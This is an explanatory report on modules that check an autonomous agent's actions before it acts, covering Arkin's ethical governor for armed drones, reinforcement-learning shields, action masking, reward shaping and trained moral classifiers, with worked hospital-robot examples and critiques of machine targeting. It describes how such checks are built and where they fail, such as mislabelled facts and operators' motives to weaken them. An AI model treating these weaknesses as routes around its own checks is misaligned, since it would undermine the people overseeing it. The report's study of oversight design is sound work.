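# Checking an agent's actions before it acts: ethical governors, safety shields and trained moral classifiers

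## What a check on an agent's actions consists of

Engineers add ethical governors, safety shields and artificial consciences to a robot or program to check what it is about to do. Each of these components compares a proposed action with a norm, which is a statement that forbids, requires or permits an action or state, sometimes only under certain conditions. If the action breaks the norm, the component blocks it, replaces it or makes it less likely. Each field has its own name for these components, so this report calls them all "checking modules".

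### From the steam governor to the moral classifier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, borrowed the term "governor" from the steam engine for a device that keeps a robot within ethical bounds. James Watt's engine of 1788 was the first to carry a centrifugal governor, according to the Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*. Spinning weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. The likeness is loose, because Arkin's governor has to stop an action before it happens, while Watt's corrects the engine's speed after it has drifted.

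The idea of a machine with explicit rules of conduct comes more from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" in March 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or stand by while one comes to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the other two.

Arkin published his design for armed robots in 2007. In 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan demonstrated in simulation a prototype called the ethical governor, which tests a proposed lethal action against coded prohibitions and obligations. In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu ran small real robots with a consequence engine, which simulates each possible next action and scores the predicted outcomes. Winfield wrote in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014) that the robot appeared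 to implement Asimov's first and third laws, though he did not claim that an ethicist would call it ethical.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published as a conference paper in 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended shields to learning agents. Engineers compute a shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues argue for a separate module because the inner workings of a learning algorithm are often complex, while enforcing a few critical safety requirements may be manageable. The same reasoning applies to the other designs.

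All of these rely on norms that people wrote by hand. In 2021 two groups turned to models trained on human moral judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, which predicts how people would judge a situation described in a sentence. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) steered an agent through text adventure games using a moral classifier, a model that scores how wrong a described action is. They called this an artificial conscience. In a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) supervised a learning agent with explicit norms and extracted the exceptions to those norms from data.

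### Agents, rewards and action values

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds a policy by trial and error. It receives a number called the reward after each action, and looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a given situation is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can.

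Suppose a hospital robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering a box of medicine, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9. At a junction, the robot has three possible actions. Going through the isolation ward takes two moves, so the reward arrives one step after the first move and the action's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going around the ward by the corridor takes four moves, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Handing the box to a porter ends the task immediately for a reward of 4. A robot that has learned these values and always chooses the highest will go through the ward, because nothing in its reward concerns the patients.

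One common way to learn such values is Q-learning. After each move the agent shifts its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just found out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. The "max" term is the value of the best action in the next situation, s′. Suppose the robot's current estimate for the ward route is 5, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot enters the ward, receives a reward of 0 for that move, and is now one move from a reward of 10. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the estimate rises from 5 to 7, and further trips bring it close to 9.

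### Four places to intervene

The hospital now adopts a norm that the robot must not enter the isolation ward. A checking module can enforce this norm at four points, and the robot's behavior depends on the point.

| Where the check acts | Through the ward | Round by the corridor | Hand to the porter | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 9 | 7.29 | 4 | Goes through the ward |
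| Option removed before the choice | Not on offer | 7.29 | 4 | Goes round |
| Choice overridden | 9, then blocked | 7.29 | 4 | Hands the box to the porter, the preset fallback |
| Action value lowered by 10 | −1 | 7.29 | 4 | Goes round |
| Reward lowered by 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.29 | 4 | Still goes through the ward |
| Reward lowered by 3 | 6 | 7.29 | 4 | Goes round, once it has learned to |

Removing options means deleting the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that guarantee safety, calls this action masking. One of the two shields that Alshiekh and colleagues describe works this way. Winfield's consequence engine does too. It inhibits the actions with bad predicted outcomes and otherwise leaves the robot's controller in charge, as he explains in *On internal models, consequence engines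 and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014). The hospital robot loses its best option and takes the second best. This method requires checking every available action before each choice, which is trivial for three actions but can take too long when a robot must act quickly among very many.

Overriding requires checking only the action the agent has picked. Arkin's governor and the other shield of Alshiekh and colleagues both work this way. Krasowski and colleagues found that a rejected action is usually replaced with either a random draw from the safe actions or a preset fallback, and they describe a further method that picks the safe action closest to the agent's original choice. If the hospital's fallback is the porter, the robot ends up with 4, whereas masking would have left it with 7.29. A random draw between the two permitted actions would average about 5.6. The module contains the norm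 but no information about the value of each route.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, so masking does not always reduce performance the least.

Lowering the action value, which researchers call policy shaping, leaves the forbidden action available. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 10 from an action's value whenever their classifier's score passed a threshold, which was enough to work almost as a ban. The same deduction would keep the hospital robot out of the ward, but a deduction under 1.71 would not change its choice. Subtracting 1, for example, would leave the ward route at 8, still above the next-best action's 7.29. If the module flagged all three actions, subtracting 10 would reduce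 their values to −1, −2.71 and −6, and the robot would still go through the ward, whereas masking all three would leave it with no action to choose.

Reward shaping intervenes during training. Each time the agent breaks the norm, the module subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the agent learns from the result. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried this, with a penalty of 0.5. That would be too small for the hospital robot, because the value of the ward route would settle at −0.5 + 9 = 8.5. A penalty of 3 brings it down to 6. At the junction, the result is the same as subtracting 3 from the action value directly, but the robot learns this lower value only by entering the ward, perhaps many times. Krasowski and colleagues note that an agent that learns about safety through its reward can be unsafe during training and has no formal guarantee of safety afterwards.

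An advantage of a penalty is that it also lowers the value of earlier choices that lead to the penalised action. If a turning leads to a place from which the ward is the only way out, the value of that turning falls too, by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 when the turning comes one step before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a penalty can also take account of what an action led to, which is sometimes the only way to tell whether it was wrong. Engineers can also combine a penalty with a safety check. In the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, training went better when the agent received a penalty each time the safety check intervened.

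### Five choices for the builder

Choosing where the module intervenes leaves most of its internal design open. The builder still has to decide where the module gets its facts, how to express the norms, whether to predict outcomes, what happens after a refusal and who may change the norms.

Labelling turns sensor data or text into the terms that the norms use. For example, a robot can only apply a norm about isolation wards if it can tell which doors lead to one. The label might come from a map, a camera with an image classifier, or a member of staff, and it often takes an inference as well. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. Errors in labelling carry over to the verdict, so the module may allow a wrong action (a miss) or block an acceptable one (a false alarm). The methods in the survey by Krasowski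 and colleagues deliberately risk false alarms to avoid misses, and they never pass an unsafe action as long as their model covers everything relevant to safety.

The norm can take several forms. Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and can attach a condition to each. Temporal logic describes sequences of events, so it can express requirements such as Alshiekh and colleagues' example that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A moral classifier has no stated norm, only a score and a threshold that someone has to set. The form matters most when every option is bad, because a plain list of prohibitions cannot rank two violations. A score can rank them, though the ranking is only as reliable as the score.

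Some modules judge only the action itself, and others work out what it would lead to. Suppose the corridor round the ward has a one-way door, and the only exit beyond it runs through the ward. Entering the corridor breaks no rule but makes a later breach certain. A module that checks only the present move will let the robot in and then have no permissible action left to approve. Looking ahead avoids this but requires a model of the surroundings, and the verdict is only as reliable as that model.

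When the module refuses an action, something else must be available for the agent to do. A delivery robot can usually stop, although not in front of a fire door, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as verified only if every situation it might lead to offers at least one further verified action. The module may also have to report the refusal to the robot's planner or a human operator, because otherwise the agent may propose the same action again.

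The hospital, the manufacturer, the nurse on duty and the regulator may each want authority over the ward rule, and they may disagree about when it applies. If the rule is written down, someone can change it by editing a line, and the designer can restrict who is allowed to do so. Changing a norm in a moral classifier means changing the training data or the threshold, and the people who supplied the original judgements are usually no longer available.

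### Norms from above and norms from examples

Surveys of machine ethics sort approaches by where the norms come from, a division that *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) credits to Allen, Smit and Wallach in 2005. Top-down approaches start from principles people have already formulated, such as Kant's categorical imperative or a legal code, and translate them into something a machine can apply. Bottom-up approaches start from cases. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), top-down approaches assume that people already know enough about the subject to write it down, while bottom-up approaches assume that a machine can learn how to act from enough correctly labelled data. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

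Writing norms down lets people inspect them and sometimes prove that a system obeys them. But rules can conflict, and the people who write them cannot foresee every case. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the second problem: helping a friend is good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. A rule-writer has to think of each such exception, whereas Delphi learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements and gets both cases right. Alcaraz objects that when a system learns from data or by trial and error, nobody can say exactly what it learned, or which norm it will favour when two conflict. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still distinguishes explicit rules from the bottom-up approach, using Delphi as its example of the latter, and argues that explicit rules often work poorly in complex, context-rich situations.

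"Bottom-up" can mean that a system learns its norms from examples, as Delphi does, or that an agent learns its behaviour from penalties. Anyone judging a checking module has to distinguish the two, because the penalties may enforce a rule that someone wrote by hand. The origin of a norm also doesn't determine where the check acts. A designer can use a written prohibition to lower an agent's reward, or a trained classifier to remove actions from its list of options. A module can also combine written and learned parts. The hospital robot, for example, could apply a written rule about the isolation ward while using a camera and a trained image model to recognise the ward.

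## Checking a proposed action against written rules: Arkin's ethical governor

In July 2006 the US Department of Defense gave Ronald Arkin about $290,000 over three years to work out an ethical basis for robots that can kill. Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) described the goal as "an artificial conscience", a phrase Hendrycks and colleagues used fifteen years later for a trained classifier. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes Arkin's version, a hand-coded ethical governor.

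The governor sits between the controller that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the controller proposes to fire, the governor either passes the command on or replaces it with no action. Arkin and colleagues write the requirement as ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, meaning that no response ρ the robot carries out may belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. The governor tests only lethal commands, so it does not check a change of course or a decision to hold fire. After a refusal, it warns the human operator that the robot was about to break a rule. It also notifies the robot's planner, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

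### How the governor stores a norm

Every norm is a record with the same fields. The report on the prototype gives one example in full, a prohibition that protects cultural property:

| Field | Entry in the example | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Separates norms that forbid force from norms that require it |
| Origin | Laws of war | Tells people where the norm comes from |
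| Active | Yes | Switches the norm on or off for a mission |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition | Explains a decision to people |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science | Explains a decision to people |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark | States when the norm applies, in terms the program can evaluate |

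Another field, the classification, groups norms by the principle behind them, such as military necessity or proportionality, so that the governor can apply them class by class.

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both halves of the logical form are true, the rule prohibits the strike. The logical form is stricter than the description above it, because it forbids attacking any identified target near cultural property, not just the property itself. It doesn't specify a distance, so whoever writes the code that decides when a target is "within proximity" also decides much of what the rule forbids in practice.

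The governor stores its rules in two databases. Norms from the laws of war seldom change and go into long-term memory, which nobody can alter without special two-key permission. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may or must fight on a particular mission, go into short-term memory. The laws of war supply only prohibitions, and every obligation to use force comes from the rules of engagement.

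### Turning sensor data into evidence

The governor's evidence generator determines whether a term such as TargetDiscriminated is true. It takes in sensor data, the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence, and produces logical assertions, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility. It posts these on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. The generator recomputes the assertions each time the controller proposes an action.

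The design relies on the robot's perception system to assign each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty. Before the mission, someone sets a certainty threshold for each class. If the threshold for "combatant" is 0.95, a reading of 0.90 makes the target ineligible, though the robot can try to get a better look. A reading of 0.96 is converted into a statement that the robot has identified the target. The governor then treats it exactly as it would a reading of 0.999, because its logic does not represent degrees of certainty.

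### The order of the tests

With the evidence posted, the governor fetches all active norms and runs through a fixed sequence. A strike goes ahead only if every one of these holds:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it, and there is a military need for it.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies.
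5. There is a way to carry out the strike that keeps harm to civilians within the permitted level.

The fourth test is unusual because it makes Arkin's governor refuse a strike unless a rule requires it, even if no rule forbids it. With no rules at all, the governor would never let the weapon fire. Most people would expect a robot to be free to do whatever no rule forbids, like the hospital robot in the previous section, which may go anywhere except the isolation ward.

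Writing F for prohibitions and O for obligations, the third and fourth tests together come to this:

not (F₁ or F₂ or … ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … )

A single prohibition is enough to stop a strike, and a single obligation is enough to satisfy the fourth test. Adding a prohibition can therefore only make the governor stricter, and adding an obligation can only make it more permissive.

Refusing by default protects against a missing obligation much better than against a missing fact. If the evidence generator overlooks a shrine beside the target, the governor finds that the prohibition protecting cultural property does not apply and moves on to the next test.

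When a prohibition and an obligation both apply, the governor always follows the prohibition. The rule can be this simple because holding fire is always possible and the design always counts it as acceptable. After a refusal, the simulated aircraft continues its mission. The one special case is an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded. The governor reclassifies that person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

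The prototype uses propositional logic, a simple system that joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". Arkin and colleagues remark that a better reasoning engine could replace it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later defended this choice in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012). They argued that the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid, and that a richer logic of obligation would better suit healthcare or close contact between people and robots.

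### How much harm to civilians the governor tolerates

A strike that passes the first four tests still has to be proportionate. The governor searches through the possible ways of carrying it out and discards any that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital. For the rest it estimates the damage to buildings and the number of people hurt, and it keeps the option with the least harm. Then it looks up whether that much collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property, is acceptable for a target of this importance. The table it uses grades military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

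| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical, which seems right, since levels 3 and 4 are identical. At level 5 the table sets no limits, so only the prohibitions could still block a strike.

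The search is meant to implement what the philosopher Michael Walzer called the principle of double intention. An older doctrine, double effect, excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Walzer thought this too lenient and wanted attackers to deliberately try to reduce such deaths, even at some risk to themselves. The governor searches for a way to reduce them, but it compares only strikes that would achieve the military aim. It holds fire only if every one of those strikes is unacceptable, even though holding fire would spare the civilians altogether.

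The written description of the 2009 algorithm had the governor refuse a disproportionate strike, but the main algorithm went straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target". The 2012 version adds the missing step, an explicit instruction not to engage if the strike can't be made proportionate.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two marked zones. One zone contains a cemetery, and the other contains a hospital and an apartment building. No important targets are known to be in the area, so the military necessity is 2. The drone's controller proposes to attack every enemy it identifies.

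In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposes to attack. The evidence generator posts, among other things, that the target is identified, inside a permitted zone and close to a cultural landmark, since the prototype counts a cemetery as one. Both halves of the logical form in the example above are true, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack without checking obligations or proportionality, and tells the planner which norm prohibited it.

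The rule protects the soldiers, and any mourners with them, because they are standing in the cemetery. The governor does not take the funeral into account, so this rule would not have covered the same people while they were walking to the cemetery along a road inside the zone.

The second scenario uses all the tests. The drone identifies an enemy convoy with the hospital a short distance to the west, the apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the target itself, and the rules of engagement create an obligation to attack enemy convoys at this level of necessity. The governor then looks for a proportionate way to attack.

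The governor rejects one option because it would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. It also rejects any option that would damage the crowded apartment building, because that would harm more civilians than the table allows at level 2. It eventually finds an option that spares both buildings. No option removes all danger to civilians, and this one could kill the people in the taxi. The governor approves the attack because the expected harm counts as low and level 2 permits low collateral damage.

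The decision about the taxi thus depends on one cell of a table whose values were made up for the demonstration. At necessity level 1, the corresponding cell is "forbidden", and the governor would have refused. At level 3, even medium damage would have been acceptable. The necessity level comes from outside the governor, and the report describes it somewhat inconsistently, as "relatively low" when introducing the mission and "moderate" when explaining the result.

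The hospital and the apartment building are both spared, but a prohibition protects the hospital at every level of necessity, while only the table protects the apartment building, and it would permit the attack at level 5. A builder who never wants a certain harm traded against military gain has to write a prohibition against it.

The governor also forbids attacks on any target near the cemetery, but near the hospital it forbids only attacks that would damage the hospital. Arkin and colleagues don't defend this difference, and the legal texts they quote don't obviously call for it. Under the rule they quote, hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, which is at least as strong as their rule on cultural property. If someone had encoded the hospital rule in the same way as the landmark rule, the governor would have refused to attack the convoy at all, and the taxi would have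 been safe.

### What the simulation tested

The two runs show that the governor works as designed. Given the right assertions, it applies the right norms in the right order and can report the norm behind each refusal. The convoy run matters as much as the cemetery run, because a governor that refused everything would have passed the cemetery test.

The simulation supplied the facts behind the assertions, so it did not test whether they would be right on a battlefield. Arkin and colleagues state that accurate identification of targets is "a major assumption of this research". By 2012 Arkin and colleagues had conceded that such accuracy was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected faster processing and more sensors to eventually make machines better at it than people. Many critics doubted this, and also doubted that facts alone would be enough to apply the laws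 of war.

The controller in the simulation was also unrealistic as a model of a finished weapon. It was deliberately designed to propose an attack every time, which is a good way to test a governor. In Arkin's full design, the controller would have its own ethical constraints, and the governor would catch any violations they missed.

The team developed a series of scenarios, but the 2009 report describes only these two in detail. It gives no miss or false-alarm rates and no comparison with human operators, so it provides no evidence for or against Arkin's larger hypothesis that robots might eventually fight more humanely than soldiers do. *Machine Ethics*, an overview of the field, credits Arkin with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor and adds that it was "not tested on real robots".

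### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's group expected the design to carry over to peaceful uses. In 2015, Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for a robot that sits in on sessions between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and steps in when someone's dignity is under threat. They describe it in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. People with Parkinson's often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver who sees a blank face may misread what the patient feels, and the relationship can suffer.

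The military version examines the robot's own proposed action and can only permit or block it, whereas the new version monitors two people and must select a response. Shim and Arkin kept the norm records almost unchanged but added a "response output" field that links each broken rule to a set of possible interventions.

They wrote six rules, drawing on clinical manuals. Four prohibit the patient from yelling, using foul language, interrupting or withdrawing into silence. The other two require that the patient stay until the session ends and that everyone remain safe.

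The labelling is more concrete than in the military version, because the sensors are ordinary ones. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, then reacts only if the voice stays a set amount above that average for a set time. Overlapping speech counts as an interruption unless it is something like "uh-huh". A pressure sensor in the chair detects whether the patient has left. A patient who only shifts position can register as having left, so the rule applies only after a delay. These refinements are meant to prevent false alarms. Shim and Arkin left the thresholds to be set by experiment.

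Several rules can apply at once, and here the governor cannot resolve this by doing nothing. An expert has ranked the rules, with safety first, and the governor chooses at random between rules of equal rank. If the patient is swearing and also at risk of injury, the robot deals with the risk first. It makes only one spoken comment at a time, though it can add gestures from a lower-ranked response if they don't interfere. It also records which interventions failed and stops repeating them.

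An occupational therapist who specialises in Parkinson's reviewed the rules and asked for changes so that the robot would not blame patients. Changing the wording would not fix the whole problem, because five of the six rules in the 2015 design concern only the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who swore or interrupted would break none of them, although the robot was meant to protect the dignity of both people.

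The group later put the governor on a humanoid robot. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers then showed videos of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them. Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, reported that the nine participants had mixed reactions. They liked the emphasis on safety but disliked the robot's commanding, critical tone. One said they would smack the robot if it said "please calm down". Participants also worried about privacy and wondered whether both parties would agree to have the robot in the room.

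A study in which nine people watched videos can't show whether such a robot would help patients, but their complaints are informative because few of them were about detection. The robot could recognise a raised voice correctly, apply the right rule and still make things worse with what it said next. This problem didn't arise with the military governor, because its only response was to hold fire. Even so, *Machine Ethics* counted the patient-caregiver robot among only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots known to its authors.

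### Autonomy readiness levels

Arkin returned to weapons, this time to grade a system's ethical performance. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the work. In January 2024 it invited proposals for its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), which is to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a 24-month, two-phase programme and compares the benchmarks to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s for how mature a technology is.

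DARPA had awarded seven contracts by December 2024, including one to Lockheed Martin (DARPA, 2024). The agency stresses that the programme builds neither weapons nor the algorithms that run them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

Arkin and Wagner set out one approach in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin. The paper is undated, but Arkin's publication list, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, places it at a robotics workshop in Los Angeles in August 2025.

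They propose "autonomy readiness levels", which consist of a number and sometimes a letter. The number measures compliance with the law. A 0 means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum, though they do not explain what the percentage is of. Letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law demands, such as A for double intention (the deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths) and B for honourable conduct. A system rated 1A would meet the legal minimum and also make a deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths.

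A weapon gets such a rating for each of the five principles in the US military's policy on responsible AI, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Nobody can prove directly that a weapon "acts ethically", so the team breaks that claim into smaller ones until each can be settled with evidence. They arrange these claims in an "ethics knowledge graph".

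The rating is based on three scores. The evaluators score the difficulty of the situation and the capability of the weapon in advance, judging capability from the weapon's specifications, design and test records. The third score depends on what the weapon does in simulation. The template for these simulations is the earlier convoy scenario, with its hospital, apartment building and taxi. A scenario generator is to produce many variants of it, and the evaluators would score the weapon's behaviour in each.

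That would fix two weaknesses of the 2009 demonstration. Evaluators could use a large set of variants to measure how often a system goes wrong, which was not possible with two hand-picked scenarios. They would also collect data on how well the weapon senses its targets, as well as on how it reasons about them. The original simulation assumed that the sensing worked.

So far it is a plan. Arkin and colleagues report no test results and do not rate any system, including the original governor on the original convoy. They mark their knowledge graph as "under development". The same four people presented another paper, on quantifying ethical difficulty, at an ethics conference in April 2026.

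## Whether a machine can supply the facts and judgement the rules need

Arkin's governor depends on another part of the robot for its facts. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war".

Critics make three claims against this assumption that are easy to confuse. Some say robots' sensors and software are not good enough yet. Others say words such as "civilian" and "proportionate" do not reduce to anything a robot could measure. And some say a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it would decide correctly. Problems with sensors and definitions affect any module that checks actions against written norms, so the dispute matters even to builders with no interest in weapons.

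### What a certainty threshold can do

Suppose a robot watches a village with 100 combatants and 900 civilians, and its controller proposes to fire at everyone who passes the certainty threshold for "combatant". With invented but plausible figures, the errors might move like this:

| Threshold | Combatants who pass (of 100) | Civilians who pass (of 900) | Civilians as a share of everyone who passes |
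|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 2 | 5% |

If the governor's other tests block no one, each civilian who passes the threshold is a miss and each combatant who fails it is a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents 36 misses and adds 20 false alarms. Raising it to 0.99 prevents only 7 more misses and adds another 30 false alarms. The two civilians who still pass are the hardest to protect, because the robot is almost certain they are combatants.

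The same threshold also gives different results in different places. On a front line with 900 combatants and 100 civilians, this robot, with its threshold at 0.95, would pick out 630 combatants and one civilian. In the village, 9 of the 79 people it picked out were civilians, so it was right only 89% of the time despite reporting at least 95% certainty. To report an accurate figure in both places, it would need a rough estimate of the share of combatants among the people around it. Arkin's group planned to adjust the certainty using outside intelligence but had not yet decided how.

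A builder needs a high certainty threshold for facts that permit force and a low one for facts that forbid it. The design allows a threshold for every class of object, so a planner could require 95% certainty before the robot treats a building as a hospital. A building that is 90% likely to be a hospital would get no protection.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions of the law tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. Arkin's design similarly sets one threshold per class for the whole mission. A commander might reasonably want to be surer before firing into a crowded street than into an empty field.

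### What the sensors can tell the governor

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that robots could not supply even the basic facts. Their cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might show that something was human, but not much else, and British teenagers were already beating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon, circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if it isn't friendly. It therefore distinguishes between targets in a weak sense, but it cannot tell an anti-aircraft battery's radar from one mounted on top of a school.

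Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. This criticism is fair, and close to what Arkin's group conceded. He also wrote that the governor had no inference engine, but the 2009 prototype ran its rules on a small logic interpreter. That correction doesn't help Arkin's case much, because an interpreter given the wrong facts will produce the wrong verdict.

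Technical progress can answer this objection, and in part it already has. Sharkey thought that some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, might arrive within fifty years. Less than fifteen years later, image models can describe what a person in an ordinary photograph is wearing, carrying and doing. Testers can measure what matters for a weapon, which is how often such a model is wrong at night, through smoke, from a moving aircraft, and about people who are trying to fool it. Those error rates may not hold, though, because fighters who learn what a robot looks for can change how they dress and what they carry.

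### Legal terms that no sensor measures

Sharkey found no definition of "civilian" in the laws of war that a programmer could write in a form a computer can apply. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Better cameras do not help a machine apply the term, because being a civilian is not something a camera can see.

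In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) explains how much interpretation it takes to distinguish civilians from combatants. Civilians lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in the fighting, and the Red Cross has published guidelines on what counts. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in a single causal step. Its purpose must also be to support one side at the other's expense, which generally excludes self-defence against unlawful violence.

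Two men might stand at their front doors at night with identical rifles, one guarding his family against looters and the other waiting to ambush the next patrol. Only the second is a legitimate target, but a perfect camera would record the same scene at both doors. The men differ in what they intend, which an observer has to infer from what has been happening in the neighbourhood. A soldier might get this wrong too, but can call out to the man or ask someone who knows him.

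Asaro contrasts this with chess, which computers mastered because nobody has to interpret its rules. Schieman adds that the laws of war are abstract and layered, that their terms vary in meaning, and that applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation.

Arkin accepts much of this. In a paper in a collection published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he acknowledged that ethical rules are usually abstract, have conditions that are open to interpretation, and often conflict. He thought that use in battle was probably a decade or two away. His description of the rules fits poorly with his group's earlier defence of simple logic, which was that the laws of war state fairly clearly what they require.

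Sharkey's argument about definitions has a gap, because it assumes someone must write the definition down. A trained model could instead learn from thousands of cases labelled by military lawyers, much as Delphi learned from crowdsourced judgements. That might work where the lawyers agree and the relevant facts are in the data. It wouldn't distinguish between the two men with rifles, who would look as alike to a trained model as to a hand-coded one.

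Proportionality is harder still, and Sharkey divides it into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In his example, such software might reduce the deaths at a school from 200 children to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which Sharkey considers a qualitative judgement that belongs to an accountable commander who knows the situation.

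Arkin's governor searches for the least harmful strike, which is the easy problem. The hard problem is deciding how much harm is acceptable, and whoever fills in the governor's table of acceptable harm decides that in advance for every strike. Engineers can test whether the governor estimates casualties accurately, but they cannot test the table in the same way because there is no record of correct answers to compare it with.

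One reply is to give the machine less to judge. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Wood argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, rather than the weapons themselves. On that view, a commander could lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians if there are none in the area. The Harpy, for example, might be acceptable over an empty desert but not over a town.

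Wood's argument is probably the most useful answer in this dispute for a builder, because limiting where a machine operates reduces what it has to recognise. A hospital robot that works on one mapped floor needs far less skill at labelling than one that roams the building. But Wood leaves the legal judgement with the commander, whereas Arkin hoped robots would follow the law better than soldiers do.

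### Matthias's objections to the idea of a governor

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the word "governor" misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, but the people who design and operate an armed robot also want to win, and a check on the robot may get in their way. Matthias argued that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

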